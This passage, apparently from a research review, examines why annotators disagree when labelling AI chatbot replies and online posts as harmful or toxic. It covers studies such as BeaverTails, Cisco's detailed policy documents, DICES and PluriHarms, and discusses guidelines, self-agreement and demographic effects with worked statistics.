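Pairs of annotators disagreed on 26.1% of the labels when they gave their own opinion and on 6.3% when they had detailed rules, about three quarters less. Label skew can't explain the large differences in kappa between the groups, because the published figures imply similar chance agreement in all three (67% in the opinion group, 68% in the short-definition group and 71% in the detailed-rules group).

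The short definition counted a post as hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group, or people for belonging to one, but it didn't define "abusive". Annotators who read it disagreed about much the same tweets as those who gave their own opinion, which suggests that they used their own views to decide what was abusive. The study of German tweets about refugees had also found that a short platform rule didn't reliably raise agreement.

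Only the detailed-rules prompt, not the short-definition one, told annotators to disregard their personal feelings. That instruction is unlikely to explain the rise in agreement from 0.15 to 0.78, but the design can't separate its effect from that of the guidelines. The study also tested only one set of guidelines, on tweets of up to 140 characters. A long chatbot conversation might raise more questions than guidelines of the same length could cover.

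Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, made a similar comparison with 400 tweets from the Davidson collection. Two students, one of marketing and one of linguistics, decided whether each tweet was toxic or offensive without any criteria. They agreed on 76.5% of the tweets, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Two other linguistics students used written criteria and agreed on 92.5%, with a kappa of 0.75. (Hou also reports AC1, but several of the published values are negative where Gwet's formula could only give a positive one, so the kappas are safer.)

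Hou's criteria replace the annotator's overall impression with a score. A slur, a swear word or another aggressive item scores one point. Features that strengthen aggression, such as a command or a rhetorical question, score half a point each, but only if the tweet also contains an aggressive item. A tweet is toxic if it has a positive score and is aimed at another person or group. A tweet in which someone swears at their own bad luck in a video game therefore scores one point but isn't toxic.

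The students agreed closely on how aggressive the tweets were (kappa 0.84) and less closely on whether the tweets had a target (0.59). One student said it didn't matter how a writer had used a phrase, because the scoring guide treated it as aggressive if some people saw it that way. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also changes part of what they measure. Students who used the guide agreed with those who did not at kappas of only 0.29 to 0.40, so the guide had changed many of the answers as well as making them more uniform.

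This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, because each condition had only two people and they differed in more than their instructions. The two who used the criteria were both linguists with five hours of training, and one mentioned a group discussion. The marketing student found many of the tweets in African American English hard to understand, so some of the rise in kappa could come from knowing the dialect.

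Training does not always bring agreement that high. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), annotators reached an alpha of 0.56 for toxicity after three rounds of training, about the middle of the 0.46 to 0.64 range that the paper quotes for earlier datasets. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit that includes Hausa, Swahili and French data, reports that kappa for political hate speech in Swahili improved from 0.435 to 0.552 over successive rounds of labelling.

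The same audit found a kappa of 0.13 for the Kenyan part of another dataset, whose creators had taken care to recruit local fact-checkers. The audit attributes this low agreement to poor categories rather than poor annotators. That may be right, but skewed labels or difficult posts could also explain it.

### How BeaverTails changed its procedure

Ji and colleagues had to rewrite their instructions while collecting BeaverTails. For the first two weeks, annotators labelled each answer's safety and ranked it against other answers in a single pass. The researchers rejected every batch from that period. Much of the ranking data was unusable because a harmlessness ranking means little if the safety labels behind it are wrong.

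The main dispute was between the researchers and the annotators, over how far a false answer should count as harmful and how a chatbot should handle topics such as marijuana legalisation and gun control. Ji and colleagues decided their criteria had been too simple, so they separated safety labelling from ranking and introduced the checklist of 14 harm categories. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%.

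The written rules covered both how to judge false answers and whether a chatbot could take sides on politics. Annotators were to judge correctness only when personal safety, law or morality was at stake. Under this rule, a false claim that Ukraine held a presidential election on January 6th, 2021 is safe, but a claim that eating 4,000 mg of salt is fine is unsafe. On political topics, a safe answer stays neutral and describes both sides, although the rules treat some moral questions as settled, such as whether Hitler was a bad person. Annotators who thought a chatbot should openly support gun control had to set that view aside.

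Over two months of quality checks, the labels' agreement with the researchers' standards rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. These figures don't measure how often annotators agreed with each other. An outside contractor employed the annotators, and its reviewers went through each batch before the researchers checked a sample of at least 10%. The researchers accepted a batch only if at least 90% of the sampled labels matched their standards.

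Ji and colleagues say the two-stage procedure contributed significantly to the improvement. But the contractor also passed annotators' questions to the researchers almost daily, and it had a commercial reason to meet the 90% threshold. It had selected the 70 annotators from about 200 candidates with a test that required them to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers.

The quality checks may explain the agreement between annotators too. Suppose two annotators each match the researchers' answer on 90% of safe-or-unsafe labels, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree with each other on

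0.90² + 0.10² = 0.82

of the labels, almost exactly the 81.68% that the BeaverTails crowd workers reached. This could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the annotators had learned one team's standard fairly well and their remaining disagreements were slips. A different research team with different views on gun control could have trained the same people to agree just as well on other labels.

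### Three hundred lines on harassment

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) replaced the usual paragraph for each category of harm with a long document that they call a constitution. Both work for Cisco AI Defense, whose customers use its filters to block harmful AI conversations. The constitution for harassment has over 300 lines, including worked examples and rulings on borderline cases. Under its rules, annotators flag a conversation only if it has all three of a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour such as threats or stalking.

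The Cisco team wrote these documents by combining its public definitions, its reviewers' notes and the instructions in its software. These sources sometimes contradicted each other, for example on whether criticism of a public figure's work could be harassment. The team debated these conflicts and recorded its rulings. It then had language models from different companies use the new documents to label real conversations. When the models disagreed, an AI system drafted a clarification and a person decided whether to accept it.

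For the main test, four people used the full documents to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing chatbots. Berlin and Swanda compared three of these annotators with three language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) that had the same documents. For each group of three, they counted the conversations on which the members did not all agree about intent, meaning whether the user was trying to cause harm or obtain something harmful.

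| Category | People: split votes per 1,000 | Models: split votes per 1,000 | People: agreement between pairs | Models: agreement between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 | 79.9% | 94.4% |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 | 98.5% | 99.1% |

When a trio splits, one of its three pairs still agrees, so the agreement between pairs follows from the split votes. The sample has only 392 conversations, and two of the differences between people and models amount to just a few of them. For harassment, the people split on about 17 conversations and the models on about 15. For hate speech, the people split on about nine and the models on about five.

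The hate speech figures may look good mainly because the collection contained little hate speech. HarmBench has no category for it, so annotators could answer "no" almost every time. The agreement in the table would correspond to a kappa of about 0.84 if 5% of the human labels were "yes", but only about 0.23 if 1% were. The paper doesn't report the share of "yes" labels, so we can't conclude from this result that a long document makes people agree about hate speech.

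Non-violent crime is the only category with a large gap, and much of that gap may come from one subject. Berlin and Swanda describe about 100 requests like "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" Their document lists piracy as a crime, but three of the four annotators did not flag these requests. The trio split on about 118 conversations. If the trio included the annotator who did flag piracy, this rule could account for most of the splits, and agreement on everything else might be close to the models'.

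Berlin and Swanda argue that people can't keep such a long document in mind, so they fall back on intuition. They examined 91 cases in which most people and most models gave different answers. Annotators often put a conversation in one category, such as financial harm, and overlooked others that also applied. They also flagged death threats with no identifiable target, which the harassment document excludes.

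This explanation is plausible, but nobody in the study labelled the conversations with a short definition, so the results can't show whether 300 lines helped people more than a paragraph would have, or were too many. Another possible explanation for the piracy labels is that the annotators knew the rule but found it hard to think of a free film as a crime, in which case a shorter document would not have helped.

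Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 labeled conversations from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT, using either a paragraph of instructions or the full document. They disagreed about harassing intent in 24.1 of every 1,000 conversations with the paragraph and in 1.0 with the full document. The largest reduction in disagreement was 57-fold, between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

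Some of that reduction may come from label skew. Under the full harassment document, annotators should flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present, and in one sample as few as 16 conversations met that standard. Two models that flag almost nothing will rarely disagree, however well they recognise harassment. The full document surely settled some ambiguities, such as whether abuse of a fictional character counts, but the 57-fold fall in disagreement doesn't measure how much better the models became at telling the cases apart.

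### Do precise rules remove disagreement or move it?

Berlin and Swanda see disagreement under a short definition as a sign that the definition is incomplete. They prefer to write the missing rule, because a vote would only average the annotators' guesses about what it should be. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues supports this view. The annotators who received detailed guidelines presumably had opinions as varied as those of the other groups, yet they could apply one standard to tweets on which earlier annotators had split. If a company already has a policy, disagreement caused by annotators not knowing it isn't useful.

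Critics object that a precise rule only moves the disagreement from annotators to the people who write the rule. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) reject the idea that every item has a single correct label. They argue that the spread of answers from a crowd shows the range of reasonable interpretations, which a strict rule would hide. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) traces some biases in language-understanding datasets to the dataset creators' instructions. A biased rule about hate speech could affect annotators in the same way, though that paper doesn't cover harm labels. Röttger and colleagues also warn that choosing one belief for all annotators to apply can exclude minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice.

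Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from the Cisco study itself. Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label the HarmBench conversations under six definitions of each category: their own short and long versions, and those of OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and the industry group MLCommons. Any two sets of labels differed on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech, and on 209 to 587 per 1,000 for non-violent crime. The model and the conversations were the same, so most of the differences must come from the definitions. Meta's definition of non-violent crime, for example, lists fraud, theft, drug offences and hacking but doesn't mention piracy.

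Even a small change in wording can alter what a rule requires. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took rules from the principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. They had one language model interpret each rule in 12 ways borrowed from legal practice, such as narrowly or broadly, and measured disagreement on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (an even split). Disagreement averaged 0.265 for a rule that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty, but only 0.027 when the rule said that a reply must not "promote or condone" them.

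The new wording is easier to apply but requires less. A strict reader could say that a cake recipe breaks the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but the recipe plainly satisfies the revised rule. Seven people reviewed the revisions, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in the ones the researchers selected. Still, He and colleagues acknowledge that a more consistent rule may not be the one its author intended. They also note that lawmakers sometimes keep a law vague so that people who want different things can all vote for it without having to argue about their differences first.

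Breaking a rule into factual questions can also change the answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote made-up rules for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments. Some participants saw a rule and decided whether an item broke it. Others never saw the rule and only said whether each feature it prohibited was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. The factual questions produced more violations on average, with 20 people judging each item in each condition. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets but less than 8 for comments. BeaverTails also relied on a checklist. Its annotators knew they were judging safety, so the effect may have been smaller, but the change of procedure could have made the labels stricter as well as more consistent.

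Annotators can also agree with each other but disagree with the rule. The first version of Cisco's harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures. A model that applied it missed 26 HarmBench conversations that were harassment according to the human labels, including 23 that all four annotators had flagged. Most of the 26 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. Berlin and Swanda later revised the document, and labels based on the new version were closer to the annotators'. Training annotators to apply the first version better would have produced more consistent labels that they thought were wrong.

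Even with the full documents, the most capable models disagreed 191 times on WildChat. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these disagreements and found that most were genuinely ambiguous. Each model cited a different passage of the same document, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. The hate speech document also did not cover a request for an article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated, and only one of the four annotators flagged it. Cisco can add a sentence to cover such requests, but what it says will depend on someone's view of genocide denial.

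The objection is right that rules don't settle what should count as harm, but they do remove a lot of disagreement among people applying the same policy, which is what a moderation team needs. They help much less when someone compares two chatbots whose makers define harm differently, because the two companies' annotators could give the same reply opposite labels even if each group agreed almost perfectly among themselves.

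Röttger and colleagues see one clear advantage in writing the rule down: outsiders can read it and object. Outsiders can do this only if the rule is public. Berlin and Swanda have not released their constitutions, because the documents describe harmful behaviour in detail and contain example attacks that people could misuse. Cisco's customers and critics can see the short definitions, but not most of the rulings that decide difficult cases.

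## Is the disagreement error, or do people hold different views?

Annotators make mistakes, but much of their disagreement about harm comes from fairly stable differences in their views. When researchers corrected a large set of toxicity labels for annotators' own inconsistency, most of the disagreement remained. Demographic groups also differ, especially over texts about race, but two people from the same group disagree almost as often as two from different groups.

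### Four causes of the same label

Suppose four annotators call the chatbot's reply about leftover antibiotics unsafe, while most of their colleagues call it safe. The first was tired and clicked the wrong button. The second labelled the user's risky plan instead of the reply. The third saw that the policy bans "dangerous medical advice" without saying whether a warning makes a dose acceptable, and guessed that it doesn't. The fourth understood the policy and thinks a chatbot should never give doses of prescription drugs. All four gave the same label, so researchers can't use kappa to tell these causes apart and need other evidence.

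| Cause | Typical pattern | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Scattered mistakes, very fast work, or one answer for everything | The annotator gives a different label when asked again |
| Misreading the task | The same mistake on every item of one type | The labels change once someone explains the task |
| Ambiguous policy | Annotators split over a type of case that the policy doesn't mention | The split closes when the policy covers that case |
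| Different views | Steady labels that fit the annotator's other labels or attitudes | The annotator understands the task, gives the same label again and can defend it |

This evidence is rarely conclusive, because detailed rules can lead annotators to choose the same labels even when their views still differ, as they probably did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

Researchers can also ask annotators for their reasons. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues) did this for a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators first explained their labels, then judged whether the labels and explanations were valid. An annotator who rejects their own earlier label has probably found a mistake. But explanations take time to write, and *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological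 research showing that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision.

The labels sometimes narrow down the cause of disagreement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators judged whether items were stigmatising and reached an AC1 of 0.62. In the next round, two of them worked with a newcomer, and AC1 fell to 0.22. The newcomer marked 66.7% of the items as stigmatising, while the other two marked 30.0% and 24.7%.

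The newcomer's AC1 with each colleague was only about 0.1, but the published figures imply that the newcomer marked between 84% and 94% of the items each colleague marked, compared with the 67% expected from random marking. The newcomer seems to have recognised most of the cases that their colleagues did and added many more, which suggests a lower threshold and not just carelessness. The figures can't show whether that threshold came from too little training or from a sincere view of what stigma is.

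### Asking the same annotator twice

Self-agreement is how often an annotator gives an item the same label when labeling it again later. It is the most direct check for inattention, but *Consistency is Key* (2023), a systematic review with some small experiments, found that language researchers rarely report it.

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measured it on Civil Comments, the collection of news comments described earlier. The dataset contains 100,696 repeat labels, which annotators gave to comments they had already labelled. The researchers aimed to find each annotator's "primary label" for a comment, the one they would give most often if they labelled it many times without remembering their earlier answers.

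Let p be the chance that a given label differs from the annotator's primary label. With two possible labels, annotators contradict themselves when exactly one of their two answers is a departure of this kind. The rate of self-disagreement, r, is therefore

r = 2p(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Few comments had enough repeat labels to estimate p for each one separately, so Gordon and colleagues grouped comments by the share of annotators who had called them toxic. When that share was 55% to 60%, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a p of 0.176.

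The rate at which annotators contradicted themselves on these comments is evidence that they held different views. If annotators were interchangeable, each with a 60% chance of calling such a comment toxic every time they saw it, their first and second labels would differ 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. The actual rate was much lower, so some annotators must have leaned steadily towards "toxic" and others away from it.

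The next step is to remove the inconsistency from the labels. If s is the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, the corrected share is

(s − p) / (1 − 2p)

For a comment that six out of ten annotators called toxic, this correction gives a toxic share of (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65%. Two randomly chosen annotators would disagree 48% of the time under the original labels and 45% of the time under the corrected ones, so perfectly consistent annotators would have disagreed almost as much.

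The correction changes the labels far more when only a few annotators dissent. If the share of dissenting labels is smaller than p, Gordon and colleagues set it to zero and treat the comment as unanimous. Across the dataset, p averaged 0.122. If p were 0.122 for every comment, annotators who labeled the same comment twice would contradict themselves about 21% of the time.

Gordon and colleagues then tested an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label. It would get a perfect score by the usual method, which compares it with the majority labels. They compared it with individual annotators' labels instead:

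| Measure | Original labels | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of the comments it calls toxic that an annotator also calls toxic | 0.710 | 0.774 |
| Recall: share of annotators' "toxic" labels that it matches | 0.413 | 0.494 |

The correction closed only 22% of the gap to perfect precision and 14% of the gap to perfect recall. When the researchers applied the same method to a task about word meanings, the imaginary classifier matched 98.7% of the original labels and 99.7% of the corrected ones, because people hardly disagreed in the first place.

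The correction probably removes too little inconsistency. In 2,662 cases, an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times, so the researchers could take the most frequent answer as the primary label. Against this better standard, the correction moved the classifier's accuracy only 27.4% of the way to where it should have been. A second method, which estimates p from the labels of similar annotators, raised recall to 0.623. Self-agreement can also be too high if people remember their earlier answers. It is therefore uncertain how much of the disagreement comes from inconsistency, but a large gap remained under both methods.

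A changed label isn't always a mistake, either. Gordon and colleagues note that a person may be torn and answer according to which part of a text they are focusing on. The opposite problem, which matters more here, is that someone who misreads the task the same way every time agrees with themselves perfectly, so this method would count their labels as a steady view.

### Finding an annotator's rules

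Oesterling and colleagues, from Harvard and Apple, looked for such consistent patterns in DICES-350, where the task was to judge only the chatbot's last reply. Their method, Annotator Policy Models, infers a set of simple rules from each person's labels, so annotators don't have to explain their choices.

The researchers listed features that a conversation might have, such as the user asking for advice or the chatbot changing the subject. A small language model marked which features appeared in each conversation. For each of the 123 annotators, a program searched for a few combinations of features that reproduced that person's "unsafe" labels. In one combination, for example, the user might make a false claim and the chatbot change the subject. The resulting rule model predicts "unsafe" if a conversation matches any of the annotator's combinations, and "safe" otherwise.

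Oesterling and colleagues also fitted a rule model to the expert labels. They then looked for rules that an annotator's model contained and the experts' model did not, and describe three patterns:

- Some annotators marked conversations unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had replied safely. The researchers call this a misunderstanding of the task.
- Some marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
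- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, which could encourage the user to continue.

The experts had labelled the example replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues attribute the second and third patterns to the policy, which was unclear about whether deflecting was good enough and how to treat follow-up questions. They think it was reasonable for annotators to object to deflection.

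These patterns can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a user makes a racist remark and the chatbot changes the subject. An annotator who judges the user's words and one who objects to the deflection will both answer "unsafe". A conversation with an equally racist remark and a firm refusal would separate them, because only the first annotator should mark it unsafe. A collection of 350 conversations may contain too few such contrasts to distinguish every annotator's reasons.

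The researchers tested the method mainly on labels from language models. They told one model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules correctly showed the difference. For five ordinary language models labelling BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons, the rules reproduced between 71% and 83% of the labels. These checks are useful, but a tired person labelling 350 conversations may be much less consistent than a language model.

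The human data also include 19 annotators whom the DICES team had excluded as unreliable, so some of the rules may describe careless clicking. Oesterling and colleagues illustrate the patterns with examples instead of counting the annotators behind each one, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement in DICES came from misreading. It also concentrates on rules that made annotators stricter than the experts, although when the experts differed from the crowd's majority label, the experts were usually stricter.

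The rules describe what an annotator objected to, but not why. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest collecting explanations to find out whether people differ in their values, estimates of risk or experience.

### Do members of a group agree with each other?

If people's backgrounds shape their views of harm, members of a group should agree with each other more than with outsiders. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested this with GRASP by dividing the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with outsiders. A ratio below 1 means members agree with outsiders more than with each other.

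Small groups can produce high or low ratios by chance, and ordinary significance tests don't suit these data because each person labelled many conversations. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore used a permutation test. They shuffled the demographic profiles among the annotators, kept everyone's labels the same, and recalculated the agreement. They repeated this many times to see how often a random group of the same size produced a value as extreme as the real one.

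On DICES-350, with the 19 unreliable annotators removed, neither age nor gender alone produced a significant result. Some combinations of race and gender did:

| Group | Annotators | Alpha within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
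| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

All five ratios passed the test at the 5% level. But the researchers tested many groups, and each test was one-sided in whichever direction the value fell, so about one random group in ten would pass. After correction for the number of tests, only two results for DICES remained significant: the ratio for White men and the agreement of Latine women with everyone else. The contrast between alphas of 0.24 for Latine women and 0.07 for Asian women is therefore suggestive at best.

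The groups are also very small. In a group of nine, two erratic annotators would be in 15 of the 36 pairs, enough to pull down the group's alpha. The "Asian" category may also combine people with opposite tendencies. A separate analysis of DICES, described below, found that East Asian women marked fewer replies unsafe than East Asian men, while South Asian women marked more than South Asian men.

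Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the high agreement among White men to the men favoring the label "safe" by nearly three to one. That can't be the whole explanation, because alpha already adjusts for how often a group uses each label.

The study's second dataset, D3 (later called D3CODE), is much larger, with 4,554 social media comments labelled for offensiveness by 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each comment received about 24 labels, including at least three from each region. Annotators used a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or more as offensive.

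Across the eight regions, alpha ranged from 0.087 in the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) to 0.143 in North America. In five of them, including North America, Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa, people agreed with each other more than shuffled groups did, even after correction for multiple tests.

These regional differences are probably real, but they are small compared with the disagreement within each region. Agreement among North Americans was 0.143, and their agreement with everyone else was 0.110. If region explained most of the disagreement, agreement among North Americans would be far higher.

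The ratio can also make a small difference look large. Among people over 50 in the Sinosphere it was 2.23, the highest in the study, but the two values behind it were only 0.137 and 0.061. It was 2.17 for people who identified as neither men nor women, a group of 41 spread across the eight regions.

Goyal and colleagues had three pools of American annotators label the same news comments. The African American and LGBTQ pools rated the comments as more toxic than the control pool did. Dutta and colleagues later measured agreement between the pools and divided it by the typical agreement within them. A result of 1 would mean that annotators agreed with people from another pool as much as with people from their own.

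| Pools compared | Agreement between pools | As a share of agreement within pools |
|---|---|---|
| Control and African American | 0.184 | 0.84 |
| Control and LGBTQ | 0.207 | 0.82 |
| African American and LGBTQ | 0.186 | 0.80 |
| Control and the original 2017 annotators | 0.117 | 0.65 |

Agreement was lower between pools than within them, but only by a fifth or less. In the last row, the 2017 annotators and the control pool differed more than any of the three identity pools did from each other, even though nobody had recruited these two groups to represent contrasting identities. The timing, the recruitment and the details of the task may have mattered more than identity.

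### Who marks more texts as harmful?

Groups can also differ in how strict they are, whether or not their members agree with each other. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) studied this in all the DICES data, with 252 annotators, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 overall safety labels. Their Bayesian multilevel model estimates each annotator's general strictness and each conversation's general level of risk. It also estimates how race, gender, age and education shift the labels, with a range of plausible values for each effect.

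Age had the clearest effect. Younger annotators marked more replies unsafe, and the model estimated a 94% probability that this effect was large by the researchers' definition. GRASP found no age effect, but the two results are compatible because older people may be more lenient on average and still disagree with each other about which replies are unsafe. The Bayesian study also had more than twice as many annotators, which may help explain the difference.

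Race and gender mattered mainly in combination. White and South Asian women marked more replies unsafe than men of the same background, and East Asian women marked fewer. Plausible values for East Asian women range from a very large effect to almost none. The annotators came from both India and the United States, but the statistical model had no separate term for country, so some of the apparent effect of being South Asian may come from living in India.

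Severity affected Indigenous annotators' ratings the most. Their estimated chance of marking a conversation unsafe rose from 20% when experts had called it benign to 53% when experts had called it extreme, while the rise for White annotators was 11 percentage points. However, only ten annotators identified as Indigenous, and the researchers had combined several very different peoples into one category.

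For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) recruited 17,280 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks. Each person rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan, and each of the 107,620 comments received five ratings. The researchers chose many comments on which people were likely to disagree. All five annotators gave the same rating to only 15% of them.

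Participants also answered questions about themselves and their experiences. Kumar and colleagues estimated how each characteristic affected the odds of rating a comment at least "moderately toxic", holding the others constant. The last column converts each odds ratio into the percentage of comments a person would call toxic if they would otherwise call 30% toxic.

| Characteristic | Compared with | Odds ratio | 30% becomes |
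|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |
| Thinks the sender should deal with toxic content | Thinks bystanders should | 0.62 | 21% |

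Gender made no significant difference, and conservatives did not differ significantly from liberals. The opinion in the last row, about who is responsible for toxic comments, changed the odds about as much as being LGBTQ+ did.

Participants who had been targets were more likely to rate comments as toxic, while those who had seen others targeted were less likely to. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets empathise with other victims and that witnesses become desensitised. But participants reported these experiences after rating the comments, so the ratings may have influenced what they remembered or counted as toxic. People who are quick to see comments as toxic may also be quicker to say they have been targets.

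Attitudes may matter most when they concern the subject of a text. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), by Maarten Sap and five co-authors, had two parts. According to Homan and colleagues, 641 people rated the same 15 posts in one part, and 173 people rated about 600 posts in the other, with six ratings per post. The posts included anti-Black remarks, vulgar language and African American English. Annotators' backgrounds and beliefs were more closely related to whether they found the anti-Black posts offensive than to their ratings of the other two kinds. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite this study as evidence that attitudes towards racism affect how people label racist language.

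Personality may also contribute to disagreement. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) developed a questionnaire about how annotators judge hate speech and tested it on 170 annotators. The answers varied with age and personality and were related to the labels annotators chose.

### How much do demographics explain?

Even if these findings hold, most of the evidence suggests that demographics explain little of the difference between one annotator and another. The published estimates from Homan and colleagues' most detailed model imply that, after allowing for demographics, annotators differed in strictness almost as much as the conversations differed in risk.

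The difference that remains between annotators of the same age, race, gender and education is large. If a typical annotator had a 30% chance of marking a reply unsafe, one who was a standard deviation stricter would have about a 61% chance, and one who was a standard deviation more lenient would have about a 9% chance.

The same model's predictors explained about 30% of the variation in labels by the researchers' measure, compared with 60% when the model also included each annotator and conversation. The 30% overstates how much demographics explain, because it includes differences between the three rounds of data collection. The last round had more unsafe conversations by design, and Homan and colleagues found that the largest differences in labels were related to the round.

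Kumar and colleagues found a similar result by adjusting the score at which Jigsaw's toxicity classifier labels a comment toxic. Choosing a separate cut-off for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, and choosing one for each person improved it by 86%. How someone labelled other comments predicts their labels much better than demographic traits such as age or religiosity.

Recruiting one annotator from each group can't capture the range of views, because nine Asian women or twelve Latine women don't all share one opinion. Homan and colleagues recommend broad recruitment and large pools. When money is short, they would rather have each person label fewer items so that more people can label each one.

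Disagreement that demographics don't explain isn't necessarily error. In Gordon and colleagues' data, people contradicted themselves much less often than they would have if everyone were interchangeable. A person can have a consistent view of what counts as toxic that their age or race doesn't predict. This is partly why Kumar and colleagues' individual cut-offs worked better than their group cut-offs, although an individual cut-off can also adapt to someone who consistently misreads the task.

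An average over all items can also hide large differences on a few. Goyal and colleagues' annotator pools differed more often on comments that mentioned African American or LGBTQ people. In one DICES conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black annotators, 70% marked the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators.

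Homan and colleagues chose that conversation as an illustration, and a few of the 350 conversations would show a gap this wide by chance. Still, they offer a plausible explanation, that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to a joke about lynching. Most of the other conversations have nothing to do with lynching, so a difference like this one would barely change the overall alpha.

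## Which kinds of harm stay contested?

Annotators disagree most about borderline requests, whatever the subject. In datasets with agreement figures for each type of harm, annotators agree more on profanity and sexual content than on most other types, but how much they agree on fraud and hate speech varies between datasets.

### Borderline requests

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that divide people. They took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety test and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write 11 versions of each, from completely benign (level 0) to unmistakably harmful (level 1). In one example, the level 0 version asks for the legal steps to buy a firearm in the United States. The level 0.5 version asks how "private sales" with no questions asked work and whether they are really untraceable. The level 1 version asks for a step-by-step guide to smuggling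 illegal firearms.

A program then picked 150 of the 62,612 prompts, with a target of nearly two thirds of the 150 from levels 0.4 to 0.6. The same 100 people in the United States rated all 150 from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant had answered each one helpfully and accurately. A question about the weather in Seattle defined 0, and a request for help with trafficking children defined 100. People relied on their own values for everything in between, so this was descriptive annotation.

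Ratings varied most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One of the most disputed prompts asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. The researchers also included six prompts with obvious answers, three harmful (average rating 92) and three harmless (average rating 7).

Some of this pattern is inevitable on a scale with fixed ends, because a prompt can average 92 only if nearly everyone rates it high. If the average rating is m, the standard deviation can't exceed √(m × (100 − m)), which is 50 for an average of 50 and 27 for an average of 92. But raters didn't have to disagree about borderline prompts, since all 100 of them could have chosen 50.

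Li and colleagues also tested what made people rate a prompt as more harmful, using AI models to identify the actions, consequences and values each prompt involved. With other features held constant, child harm, self-harm and crime raised the ratings, while psychological and social harm lowered them.

A lower average rating doesn't mean more disagreement. A prompt that everyone rates 30 has the same average as one that half the annotators rate 0 and half rate 60, but annotators disagree only about the second. The result for psychological harm therefore doesn't show that people disagree about it more than about child harm. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated AI-generated images for harm to themselves and to others. They rated harm to themselves lower on average, and overall reliability was only 0.24, but neither result shows which kind of harm they disagreed about more.

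Differences in how heavily groups weighed a feature are better evidence of dispute. In the PluriHarms data, child harm raised ratings overall, but White, straight and liberal annotators each gave it slightly more weight than other annotators did. Religious annotators gave slightly more weight to sexual content. None of these effects was larger than 0.04 standard deviations, so they explain very little of the disagreement about any one prompt.

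Prompt features explained about 27% of the variance in ratings, while annotators' traits alone explained about 2%. This gap depends on which prompts the researchers chose, so it doesn't show that a prompt's content matters about twelve times as much as who is reading it. The prompts ranged from benign to plainly harmful, which gave the prompt features a lot of variance to explain. For example, if differences between prompts contribute 500 units of variance, traits contribute 20 and everything else contributes 480, then traits explain 2% of the total. If the researchers had instead chosen 150 prompts that all had the same average rating, the 500 units would disappear and the same annotators' traits would explain 4%.

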